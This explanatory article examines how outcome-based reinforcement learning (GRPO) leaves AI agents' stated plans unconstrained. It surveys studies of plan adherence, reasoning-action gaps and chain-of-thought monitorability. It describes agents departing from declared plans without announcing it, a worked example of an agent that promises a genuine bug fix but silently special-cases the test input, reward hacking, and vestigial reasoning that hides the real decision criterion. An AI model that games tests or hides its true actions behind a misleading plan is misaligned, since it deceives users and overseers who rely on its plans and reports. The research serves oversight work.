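# Outcome-based reinforcement learning and the gap between what AI agents plan and what they do

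## What does outcome-based training reward, and what is a stated plan?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains AI models by automatically scoring only the final result of each attempt, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether a repaired program passes its tests. Developers rely on it heavily for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and for agents, which are language models that work through a task on a computer in many steps. Agents often write a stated plan, which describes what they are about to do. They may or may not follow it, and the score is the same either way if the result is the same.

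### One agent and one bug

Bug fixing is a common training task because a machine can check the result. In a simple version from *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training agents that use tools, the agent gets a real bug report, a copy of the project's code and a single tool, a command shell. Over many turns, it uses the shell to read, search and edit the code and to run tests. Hidden tests then run on the edited code, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

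*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) traces one run of this kind step by step. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, worked inside SWE-agent, a program that connects a language model to a code repository. In step 1 it opened the faulty file, nanops.py. It then wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug (steps 2 and 3), edited the file (4), wrote and ran a more thorough test (5 to 7), edited the file again for corner cases (8), re-ran the test (9) and submitted. The model can reason in writing before each command, and the computer's reply comes back to it as text. The whole attempt is therefore one long string of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, containing the model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies.

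In that run the plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate) came from the agent's instructions, but many agents write their own. On the same bug, an agent might write, before touching any file, "I'll write a test that reproduces the error, correct the calculation in nanops.py, then run the existing tests." The plan might appear in its chain of thought, which users often never see, or in a message to the user. Either way, nothing forces the next command to match the plan. Liu and colleagues describe even an instructed plan as only advisory, because the model chooses each action from its whole current context, and the plan's influence may fade as error messages and file contents fill that context.

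### How a score changes the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several attempts at the same task, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

*SWE-Master* (2026) uses a typical scoring rule. An attempt earns 1 if its patch passes every test that the bug had broken and every test that already passed, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that runs out of time or turns keeps only a fraction of its reward, and an attempt that fails because its container didn't start is left out of the training update. Neither adjustment depends on what the agent had said it would do.

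A widely used method for turning scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task the model produces a group of attempts (64 per question in the original work) with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. The advantage of attempt i is its reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If one attempt in four passes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over the tokens t of each attempt and then over the attempts:

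min( ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL

Here ρᵢₜ is the probability that the model being trained gives to token t of attempt i, given everything before it, divided by the probability that the earlier version gave that token when it produced the attempt. Making the token more probable increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes the gain from pushing the ratio far outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the KL term penalizes drifting away from a reference model.

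The subscripts carry the point that matters for plans. The ratio ρᵢₜ differs from token to token, but Aᵢ has no t in it. At the start of an update every ratio equals 1, and, leaving aside the penalty and a division by length, attempt i pushes the model in the direction

Aᵢ · ( Σ over plan tokens ∇ log p + Σ over action tokens ∇ log p )

where ∇ log p is the change in the model's parameters that makes a given token more likely. One number multiplies both sums. *FIPO* (2026) spells this out: GRPO gives uniform credit to every step, whatever the step contributed to the outcome. A plan that played no part in a success gains the same advantage as the edit that produced it. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, does give each token its own advantage, but it has to train a second model of comparable size to estimate them, and with an outcome reward those estimates still trace back to a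 single score at the end.

A pass/fail reward also discards information about the quality of each attempt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, point out that when all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if some of the failures came close. Passing runs can also differ in quality. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents on real GitHub issues, found that 10.7% of the passing runs it analysed were what it calls Lucky Passes, which would earn full marks from a test-based reward despite blind retries, missing verification or work done out of order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

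The alternative is a process reward, which scores intermediate steps. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. A plan at the start is therefore credited with the scores of all the steps after it, while a late edit is credited only with its own score and those of the steps that follow.

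The designer of a process reward chooses what it measures, and it need not measure the plan. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use a rubric to score a coding agent's intermediate steps, arguing that one verdict after tens or hundreds of steps gives little information about which decisions helped. Wu and colleagues have the model being trained compare its own attempts that got the same test result and prefer those with better debugging. The summaries it compares keep the exact commands but leave out the agent's thinking, so a plan written in that thinking could contradict the commands without affecting the comparison.

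Outcome rewards affect the reasoning too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that under pure outcome training, the only pressure on the reasoning is to help reach a correct answer. Process supervision adds direct pressure, for example towards shorter reasoning or valid steps. The paper also warns that rewarding outputs that look good may indirectly change the reasoning, because the same parameters partly produce both the reasoning and the final output.

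### Adherence, quality, faithfulness and monitorability

Suppose the agent carries out all three steps of its plan, but the bug turns out to be in another file. Its plan adherence (how fully its actions carry out the stated plan) is perfect, but its plan quality (how well the plan suits the task) is poor. For this reason, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) score the two separately in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (goal, plan, action). Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* and also check whether the steps happen in the declared order.

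Liu and colleagues score an agent's adherence to a plan as the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases that appear in the run, the share that first appear in the right order, and a number that falls when the run includes phases outside the plan. In one of their examples, an agent went straight from navigation to patching and then submitted, so it covered two of the four planned phases and scored 0.5 on the first measure. Another agent tried to reproduce the bug before navigating the code and scored 0.75 on order.

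Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer or action. An agent can write that the error message points to nanops.py and then edit nanops.py, when it chose that file because it had memorised the published fix from its training data. The agent adheres fully to its plan, but its stated reason is false. Researchers cannot simply read off a network's computation, so they usually test faithfulness through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives a predictor the model's answer and reasoning on one question and asks it to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered one. Faithful reasoning should make that prediction more accurate.

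Monitorability is how well a reader of the written reasoning can tell what the model is doing, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which monitorability diverged from faithfulness. In one, a jury of three OpenAI models judged security analyses that an open model had written about pieces of code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, but it matched the human verdict exactly on only 42% of held-out cases. Always guessing the most common verdict would have matched 53%. There was still some evidence that the reasoning was connected to the answers. When the researchers suppressed an internal signal associated with spotting a vulnerability, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared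 with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This effect is modest and does not prove that the reasoning was faithful.

In the other study, by contrast, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed the model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, and seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A monitor's success may therefore not depend at all on the reasoning it reads.

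### Gaps between reasoning and action

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, compare each step taken by agents that operate phone apps with a known correct action, and distinguish two kinds of gap. An execution gap occurs when the reasoning names the right action but the agent takes a wrong one. An agent might correctly conclude that it should tap "Confirm", for example, and then tap "Cancel". A reasoning gap occurs when the action is right but the reasoning implies a different one. An agent might conclude that it should scroll down, but then tap the search icon, which is the correct action. Execution gaps were more frequent in their tests.

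Dong and colleagues have another model read the agent's reasoning, together with the screenshot and any history, and predict what the agent should do next. They treat this prediction as the action the reasoning implies. If the reasoning implies one wrong action and the agent takes a different wrong action, the step is counted only as "both wrong" and the mismatch is missed. The method also needs a correct action for every step, which open-ended work such as bug fixing rarely has.

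### Replanning and unannounced departure

A plan can go out of date as the agent works. For example, its first test may show that the fault is in a function that calls nanops.py, rather than in nanops.py itself. If the agent writes this down and names the other file before editing it, it has replanned, which is fine. If it edits the other file without saying so first, it has made an unannounced departure from the plan, even if the fix is correct and the commands are identical to those in the first case. Explaining the change in the closing summary is too late, because anyone relying on the plan had no chance to object before the edit.

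Jia and colleagues include this distinction in the instructions for their plan adherence judge, a language model that scores runs from 0 to 3. To score 3, an agent must give explicit reasoning for any step it skips, reorders or changes, deviate only in response to unforeseen external factors, and then follow the revised plan exactly. A run that drops or replaces several steps without explanation gets 0. An omitted step counts against adherence even when the final answer is no worse. In one example of a failure, a research agent planned to start by using a search tool to locate a climate report, but its code instead tried to open a file under a hard-coded name that no search had returned.

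Oota and colleagues distinguish a predefined plan, which stays fixed, from a sequential plan, which the agent updates as observations come in. Adherence to a sequential plan can only mean following the latest version, so an agent that rewrote its plan before every command would never depart from it, and a reader would learn little from the plan beyond the next command. Jia and colleagues partly address this with a separate judge for plan quality, which checks whether each new plan responds to whatever prompted the change. In one case the judge was meant to catch, the agent's tools had failed and its "updated" plan was identical to the old one.

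### Who reads the plan

In ordinary outcome-based training, the model's stated plan is saved in a log, and often its only further use is as context for the model's own next steps.

A user may read the plan before the agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode for this, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The agent explores the code and writes a plan, and edits stay blocked until the user approves it, unless the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The user can rewrite the plan before approving it. After approval, the user either reviews each edit or lets the agent proceed under automatic checks. These checks assess whether an action is acceptable, not whether the plan mentioned it. Anthropic's course material therefore advises teams to track how often the merged change still matches the plan.

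Readers may also see only a provider's summary of the agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues note that such a summary can lose the hedging and backtracking of the original. Like the user, an automated monitor in deployment does not set the reward, though it can raise an alarm or block an action.

A separate executor may read the plan to carry it out. In one of Oota and colleagues' set-ups, the model writes a plan and hands it to a general-purpose executor that alternates between brief reasoning and an action. This executor has the plan in its context but can still depart from it. In another, the model declares which kind of planning the task needs, and a fixed program sends the task to an executor whose control flow enforces that structure. The plan's content is useful here in a way that it isn't in a log, because the executor has to work out anything the planner leaves out.

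The remaining reader is a grader in training, which bases reward on the wording itself. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because a model might learn to omit incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. In 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both incidents involved chains of thought, but a plan that an agent posts for a user to approve is ordinary output,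 so a policy worded like OpenAI's does not stop developers from grading it.

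## How often do agents depart from the plans they state?

Agents often depart from their stated plans, especially when the plans are long. In the most direct test, agents kept to their plans in fewer than half of the runs on three of four benchmarks. The rate depends a lot on what counts as a departure, and none of the studies was designed to test whether outcome rewards cause the departures.

### Plans handed to a generic executor

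Oota and colleagues tested three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and real GitHub bugs (SWE-bench Verified). Each model wrote its plan for the general-purpose executor, which was free to depart from it.

A rule-based program then compared the plan with the actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every checkable step appeared among the actions in the declared order, and extra actions did not count against it. For example, one agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but this run would still pass.

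Even by this rule, only 22–27% of runs kept the plan on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web and 12–25% on SWE-bench, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for these three benchmarks together, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. The rates were higher on WebArena, at 42–68%.

Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this drop is expected, because one missed step fails the whole plan. An agent that kept each step with probability 0.8 would keep 41% of four-step plans and 17% of eight-step plans. On Mind2Web, a constant chance per step accounts for most of the drop between four and eight steps. On ALFWorld, the drop was steeper than a constant chance would predict. Gemma's rate fell from 50% for plans with four or five steps to 5% for those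 with six or seven, compared with a predicted rate of about 36%. The limit of 24 actions per task may have contributed.

These percentages are rough. Two people independently judging 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and the program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The program also compares each run with the plan as first declared. DeepSeek-V4 labelled most of its ALFWorld plans "sequential", meaning open to revision, so some of its departures may be legitimate replanning.

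A judge model gave DeepSeek-V4's ALFWorld plans an average score of 2.84 out of 3, so bad plans don't explain the agent's failures. It completed only 48% of the tasks with a plan, barely more than the 44% it completed without one.

### Executors that enforce the plan

Oota and colleagues address this by running each type of plan through an executor that enforces its structure. Besides predefined and sequential plans, the model can choose a hierarchical plan, in which an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. It can also choose "search", in which it writes up to four alternative plans, the executor tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best run.

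DeepSeek-V4's results show what this did to task success:

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the plan, no enforcement | Success, no enforcement | Success, enforcing the type the model chose | Success, best single type for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 45% | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
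| WebArena | 68% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |

The headline gain on ALFWorld, from 48% to 92%, comes from using search on every task, which gives the agent several tries. Extra tries alone explain little of the gain, since three runs of a plan-free agent with the same judge reached only 53%. But search also explores alternatives, so the gain doesn't come only from sticking to a plan. The 72% reached when the model picks the type of plan itself is a fairer estimate of what enforcement adds. On WebArena, the same change made no difference for this model.

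Enforcement also ensures that the agent follows the steps in order, but not that it finishes them. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans had almost 14 steps on average. The agent completed about two of them before it ran out of budget, and it finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. Hierarchical plans were still its most successful type on SWE-bench, so nearly all the bugs it fixed with them came from runs that left part of the plan undone.

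### Plans written by developers

Liu and colleagues studied plans supplied in the agent's instructions, so their results bear only indirectly on plans that agents state themselves. This let them change the plan and observe the effect. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models under eight conditions: the standard plan (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), no plan, the standard plan repeated every five steps, and five versions with a phase removed, added or moved.

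All four models solved fewer bugs without the plan, but they still followed much of the standard workflow. Devstral-small, a coding model, mostly went through all four phases in order without being told to, which suggests that some apparent adherence is habit. When the instructions told it to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still tended to reproduce the bug first. Its average score for order on solved bugs was 0.75, the score an agent would get by using the old order every time.

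Agents could do worse with a poor plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini did much worse when its plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have caught. Adding a run of the existing tests at the start of the plan appeared to distract DeepSeek-V3, which then had to deal with long test output before it had found the bug. DeepSeek-R1's decline is harder to interpret. When its plan left out the reproduction phase, it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 tasks, a basic operating failure that has little to do with how well it follows plans.

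Following a good plan could also hurt performance. Each model solved some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then got stuck trying to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the model might have memorised the fix.

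Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but adherence improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The reminders may therefore have helped mainly by pulling agents back from irrelevant parts of the code.

### Mismatches at a single step

Dong and colleagues compared the reasoning and actions of phone-using agents at each step, since looking only at a whole run can hide where the two diverge. Across six models and three datasets, execution gaps (right reasoning, wrong action) affected 2–22% of steps and reasoning gaps (right action, wrong reasoning) affected 2–11%. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The difference was largest for GUI-Owl-7B on a set of Chinese apps, where 22% of steps had execution gaps and 3% had reasoning gaps.

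The exceptions are more relevant to the effects of training. AgentCPM-GUI, which was trained on Chinese apps, chose the correct action on 91% of steps in that dataset, far more than any other model. It also had a reasoning gap of 8%, against 2–3% for the others. Dong and colleagues suggest that training taught it to choose actions directly from the screen, regardless of its stated reasoning.

Among versions of the UI-TARS agent with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, both kinds of gap shrank with size. The paper reports that the largest version still had execution gaps above 10%, but it also lists about 9% for the 7-billion version on the same benchmark, so the exact level is uncertain. The model used to infer what the reasoning implied matched human judgement in 77–94% of cases, after the researchers had discarded the cases on which people disagreed. Its error rate is therefore as large as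 many of the gaps it was used to measure.

Dong and colleagues' method misses mismatches in which the reasoning and the action are both wrong. To catch these, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning directly with the action taken. Three judge models each predicted the action from the reasoning 32 times, and the study took the majority verdict. This procedure was right 90% of the time on a hand-labelled test set. In about 25% of 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, the action didn't match the reasoning. The agent took the correct action on 74% of the matching steps and 18% of the others. In a sample of 108 mismatches, 61% involved the wrong type of action, such as scrolling instead of tapping, and 37% involved the right type of action on the wrong target.

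### Actions that contradict the model's own information

An agent might also act against what it knows, whatever it has written. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to estimate where the model "believed" it was and whether it had the key. They then inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. With b as the estimated belief and V(a) as the value of the position that action a leads to, the gap for the action taken is:

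gap = maxₐ E_b[V(a)] − E_b[V(action taken)]

A gap of zero means that the model took the best action according to its own beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong. The gap doesn't measure plan adherence, because its calculation doesn't use a written plan. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate action and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. However, the value estimates predicted the model's choice among four directions only 29% of the time before reasoning, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and only 45% of the time after reasoning.

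Three cases are closer to an execution gap. The model chose to walk into a wall, although when asked separately it correctly answered that the wall blocked the way.

The same experiments suggest that the written reasoning influenced the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, it assigned that decision's action a probability of 0.60–0.67, compared with 0.13–0.17 for the action it had originally taken. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed its preferred action in every case where it was less than 70% confident, and in 62.5% of cases where it was at least 95% confident. So in this simple setting reasoning and action were strongly linked, even though some actions went against the model's own information.

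### What else could cause the departures

All these researchers tested finished models, which had been through pretraining, training on examples and often several kinds of reinforcement learning, so their results don't isolate the effect of the outcome reward. Liu and colleagues speculate that DeepSeek-R1's breakdowns come from optimising for short-term reward, but they didn't test this. R1 followed the standard plan less closely than DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same pretrained base with far less reinforcement learning. The rest of their training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the difference.

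Several other explanations fit the same evidence:

- Weak execution skill. An agent that means to tap one button and hits another has departed from its plan by accident. The smaller gaps in larger models fit this, as do the steps where GUI-Owl-7B chose the right type of action and the wrong target. Outcome training should reduce such slips, because they cost reward.
- Long contexts. The plan's influence may fade as the context fills. DeepSeek-V3's improvement with reminders supports this, and so does the steep fall in adherence for longer plans on ALFWorld.
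- Sensible adaptation. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs, where the report probably already pointed to the fault, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.
- Learned habits. Devstral-small's preference for its usual order could come from imitating example runs as easily as from a reward.

To separate the effect of the reward from these causes, researchers would need to save copies of one model before, during and after outcome-based training, then run them all on the same tasks with the same executor and the same limit on actions. Each copy would work from its own plans and also from a common set, because training can change the plans a model writes. A model that had learned to write shorter plans would look more faithful on Oota and colleagues' test even if it followed its plans no more closely than before. The scoring would count replanning separately from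 unannounced departures.

The comparison also needs a control in which the same starting model is trained for as long on the same tasks, but by imitation or with a reward that also covers the plan. If unannounced departures rose only under the outcome reward, among runs with similar plan lengths and success rates, the reward would be the likely cause. Researchers have compared the faithfulness of models' reasoning before and after training, but a model that explains an answer faithfully may still fail to carry out a plan.

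Qu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model on the same phone tasks in two ways, by imitation and with a version of GRPO that rewarded the correct action and ignored the reasoning. They repeated this with 11 amounts of data. The GRPO models chose the correct action more often, especially in unfamiliar apps. But the only reported check of whether actions matched reasoning was on a different model, GUI-Owl-7B, so the results don't show whether the GRPO models also departed from their reasoning more often than the imitation models did.

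## Why does an outcome reward leave the plan unconstrained?

An outcome reward leaves the plan unconstrained because the reward depends only on the results of the agent's actions, and nothing in the training update compares those actions with the plan. Training can still change how an agent writes its plans, but only because some kinds of plan appear more often in attempts that score well. The argument is mostly mathematical, with some support from experiments on toy models and small language models.

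### From the reward to the update

Suppose a bug-fixing agent makes two attempts with the same commands. Both times it opens nanops.py and adds a special case for the one input that the tests use, which leaves the bug in place for every other input. Before the edit, it wrote "I'll special-case the input from the bug report" in one attempt and "I'll correct the calculation" in the other. The tests run on the same edited code, so both attempts get a reward of 1. If they belong to the same GRPO group, they also get the same advantage, and the trainer reinforces the false plan as strongly as the true one.

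To see what this does over many attempts, write z for the plan and a for the actions that follow it. The probability of a whole attempt splits into two factors, because the agent writes the plan before it acts:

π(z, a) = π(z) · π(a | z)

The reward R(a) depends on the actions alone. Let M(z) be the average reward of the attempts that begin with plan z, and J the average reward overall. The direction in which training pushes the model then also splits into two terms:

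∇J = E[ (M(z) − J) · ∇ log π(z) ] + E[ (R(a) − M(z)) · ∇ log π(a | z) ]

The left-hand term changes the plans. A plan becomes more common if the attempts that begin with it score better than average, whether or not the agent carried it out. The right-hand term changes what the agent does after a given plan. An action becomes more common if it scores better than the other actions the agent tries after the same plan. Neither term rewards carrying out the plan or penalizes contradicting it. GRPO gives the whole attempt one shared advantage instead of computing M(z). Averaged over many attempts, and leaving aside scaling and clipping, its updates push in the same direction.

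The left-hand term does put some pressure on plans. A plan that names the right file may make the right edit more likely, so M(z) is higher for that plan and training favours it. This pressure is strongest when the model needs its written plan to succeed. But it favours plans that lead to good results, and a plan can do that without accurately predicting what the agent will do.

In practice, outcome-based training can still influence the plan indirectly, though not by rewarding the agent for following it. *SWE-Master* reduces the reward when the agent runs out of turns, so a long plan can lower the score. GRPO's KL penalty keeps the model, including its planning habits, close to a reference model. The same parameters also produce both the plan and the actions, so a change to one can affect the other.

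### A worked example

The following illustration uses made-up numbers. Suppose a genuine fix passes the tests 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 on average, and a shortcut always passes and earns 1, whether or not the agent announces it. Two probabilities describe the agent:

- p is the chance that its plan announces the shortcut, in which case it always takes it.
- q is the chance that it takes the shortcut after a plan that promises a genuine fix.

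The expected reward is

J = p + (1 − p)(0.4 + 0.6q)

The slope of J is 0.6(1 − q) in p and 0.6(1 − p) in q. The slope in p comes from the plan term, and is the difference between the reward of 1 after a plan that announces the shortcut and the reward of 0.4 + 0.6q after a plan that promises a fix. The slope in q comes from the action term. After a promise, the shortcut earns 0.6 more than the fix, and the agent promises a fix in a fraction 1 − p of its attempts. Swapping p and q leaves J unchanged, so announcing the shortcut and taking it silently raise the reward equally well.

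A language model computes probabilities from unbounded numbers called logits, which training adjusts. The logit of a probability x is ln(x / (1 − x)). If p and q each have their own logit, gradient ascent raises the logit of p at a rate of 0.6p(1 − p)(1 − q) and the logit of q at a rate of 0.6q(1 − q)(1 − p). The logit of q therefore rises q/p times as fast as the logit of p. If p starts at 0.01 and q at 0.10, the logit for the silent habit at first rises ten times as fast, because the agent already does it more often and training has more examples to reinforce.

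The gap then widens. Converting the logit changes into changes in p and q multiplies them by p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) again, which gives

dp / [p²(1 − p)] = dq / [q²(1 − q)]

Integrating both sides shows that ln(x / (1 − x)) − 1/x rises by the same amount for p as for q. When q goes from 0.10 to 0.99, this quantity rises by 15.8, from about −12.2 to 3.6. For p, which starts at 0.01, the same gain raises it from about −104.6 to −88.8, which brings p only to 0.012. The agent therefore barely learns to announce the shortcut, because once taking the shortcut is routine, announcing it adds almost no reward.

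The table shows how often each kind of attempt occurs at the start and when the stronger habit reaches 0.99, both for these starting values and with them swapped.

| | Start (p = 0.01, q = 0.10) | End | Start (p = 0.10, q = 0.01) | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the shortcut and takes it | 1.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% | 99.0% |
| Promises a fix and takes the shortcut | 9.9% | 97.8% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
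| Promises a fix and attempts it | 89.1% | 1.0% | 89.1% | 1.0% |
| Average reward | 0.465 | 0.994 | 0.465 | 0.994 |

In one case, the agent ends up promising the fix but taking the shortcut in about 98% of attempts, while in the other it almost never does. The reward in both cases is the same at every point in training, so a developer who watched only the reward curve couldn't tell which agent they had.

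The final split is less lopsided when p and q start closer together. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, silent shortcuts make up about 81% of attempts at the end and announced ones about 18%. If p and q start equal, they rise together, and announced shortcuts end up more common because the agent writes its plan first and takes a silent shortcut only in attempts where the plan did not announce one.

The 98% also depends on the update rule, because gradient ascent on logits widens the initial gap between silent and announced shortcuts. If training instead multiplied the probability of each kind of attempt by a factor that depended only on its average reward, the ratio of announced to silent shortcuts would stay at 1 to 9.9, since both earn the same reward. About 91% of attempts would then end as silent shortcuts. The reward doesn't favour candour or concealment under either rule, so which kind of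 shortcut dominates depends on how common each was before training.

How often the genuine fix works affects only the speed of training. If it passed 95% of the time instead of 40%, the shortcut's advantage would shrink from 0.6 to 0.05, and training would follow the same path 12 times more slowly. The slowdown could still matter a lot, because real training runs stop. A real agent might also get better at genuine fixes in the meantime, which the example rules out.

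Real agents may well be more like the left-hand side of the table than the right. Agents learn to write plans from examples of sensible engineering plans, which rarely include "I'll special-case the test input". A shortcut is more likely to come up after the agent has written its plan and several genuine fixes have failed. The agent could still announce the change of plan before making the edit, but an outcome reward gives it no more reason to do that than to announce the shortcut at the start.

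### Do starting habits decide in trained models?

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved a more general version of this result. They treat a model as a mixture of several fixed ways of behaving, or policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and average reward rᵢ. Training adjusts the logits behind the weights. The push on each logit is wᵢ(rᵢ − J), so for two policies i and j that both earn the highest reward r*, the difference between their logits changes at the rate

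(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − J)

This is positive whenever policy i is ahead and the average reward J is below r*, so the lead keeps growing until J reaches r*. With enough training, policies that earn less than r* all but disappear.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They first trained it by imitation on 1,500 example answers so that it answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. Then they used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B.

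The reward didn't score the name, which spread because it came with correct answers. In a variant where the two policies reasoned in different languages, English or Chinese, training on either label again damaged performance on the other. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can select a combination of behaviours, including text it doesn't score. But the researchers built these combinations into the model beforehand, and Bob received no reward on label A. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case that matters most for plans, where two habits receive the same reward and differ only in their starting frequency.

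That case appears in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a set of simulations by Geodesic, an AI safety research group. With two equally rewarded actions and one worse one, whichever of the good actions started out more likely came to dominate. When the two started out equally likely and the simulated trainer sampled only a limited number of attempts per step, as real trainers do, different runs ended up with different preferences between them. Smaller batches and larger steps made the runs differ more. Chance in the first few updates can therefore shape the final behaviour as a starting habit does, and two training runs from the same model might produce agents that differ in how candid they are.

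In another of Geodesic's simulations, a faithful attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always works. If hacking is rare enough at the start, the model first learns to do the task faithfully, but it switches to the hack with enough further training. Starting with little hacking therefore delays the higher-reward behaviour but doesn't prevent it. When two behaviours earn the same reward, such as announcing a shortcut and hiding it, further training doesn't cause such a switch. Geodesic cautions that these simulations don't prove that language models behave the same way.

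Some evidence from richer settings suggests that training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. In a controlled study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that training led the model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems. Choosing the right strategy sometimes mattered more than getting better at one. If plans work similarly, much of an agent's candour would come from its pretraining data rather than from the outcome reward.

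Training can override a model's starting habits, though. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training selects for reward-seeking reasoning, meaning explicit thinking about how to get a high score. Even if such reasoning starts out very rare, it can become dominant when the training tasks are diverse enough. The diversity needed rises roughly as a power law as the starting probability falls. A rare pattern can therefore become common if it has a general advantage. In the worked example, candidly announcing the shortcut has no such advantage, however many tasks the agent trains on. It would gain one if writing the shortcut down helped the agent carry it out.

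### Vestigial reasoning

The same logic explains why a model might keep writing text that it no longer uses. Training reinforces whatever text came before a good result, even if the text contributed nothing. Some researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that remain after losing their function.

A trainer might reward a model for approving or denying loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and denying Americans. Early in training, the model sometimes approves a Canadian by chance after writing a paragraph about the applicant's savings. It earns the reward, and the update makes both the approval and the paragraph more likely. Over many updates, the model learns to respond directly to nationality when it gives its answer, with no written step in between. The paragraph about savings stays because it doesn't reduce the reward. When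 researchers made a model that had gone through this kind of training answer without writing any reasoning, most of its decisions stayed the same.

The same form of outcome reward can make a model's reasoning mention the real criterion more often or less often, depending on what the model already associates with that criterion. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is positive. A model that brings up income will nearly always conclude that a high income is good, so mentions of income go with correct answers and become more common. Now suppose the rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. The model still tends to think that a high income is good, so its attempts that mention income tend to be wrong. Training makes those mentions rarer, even as the model learns to use income in its decisions. This would explain why, in experiments of this kind,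 models sometimes mentioned the deciding attribute more after training and sometimes less.

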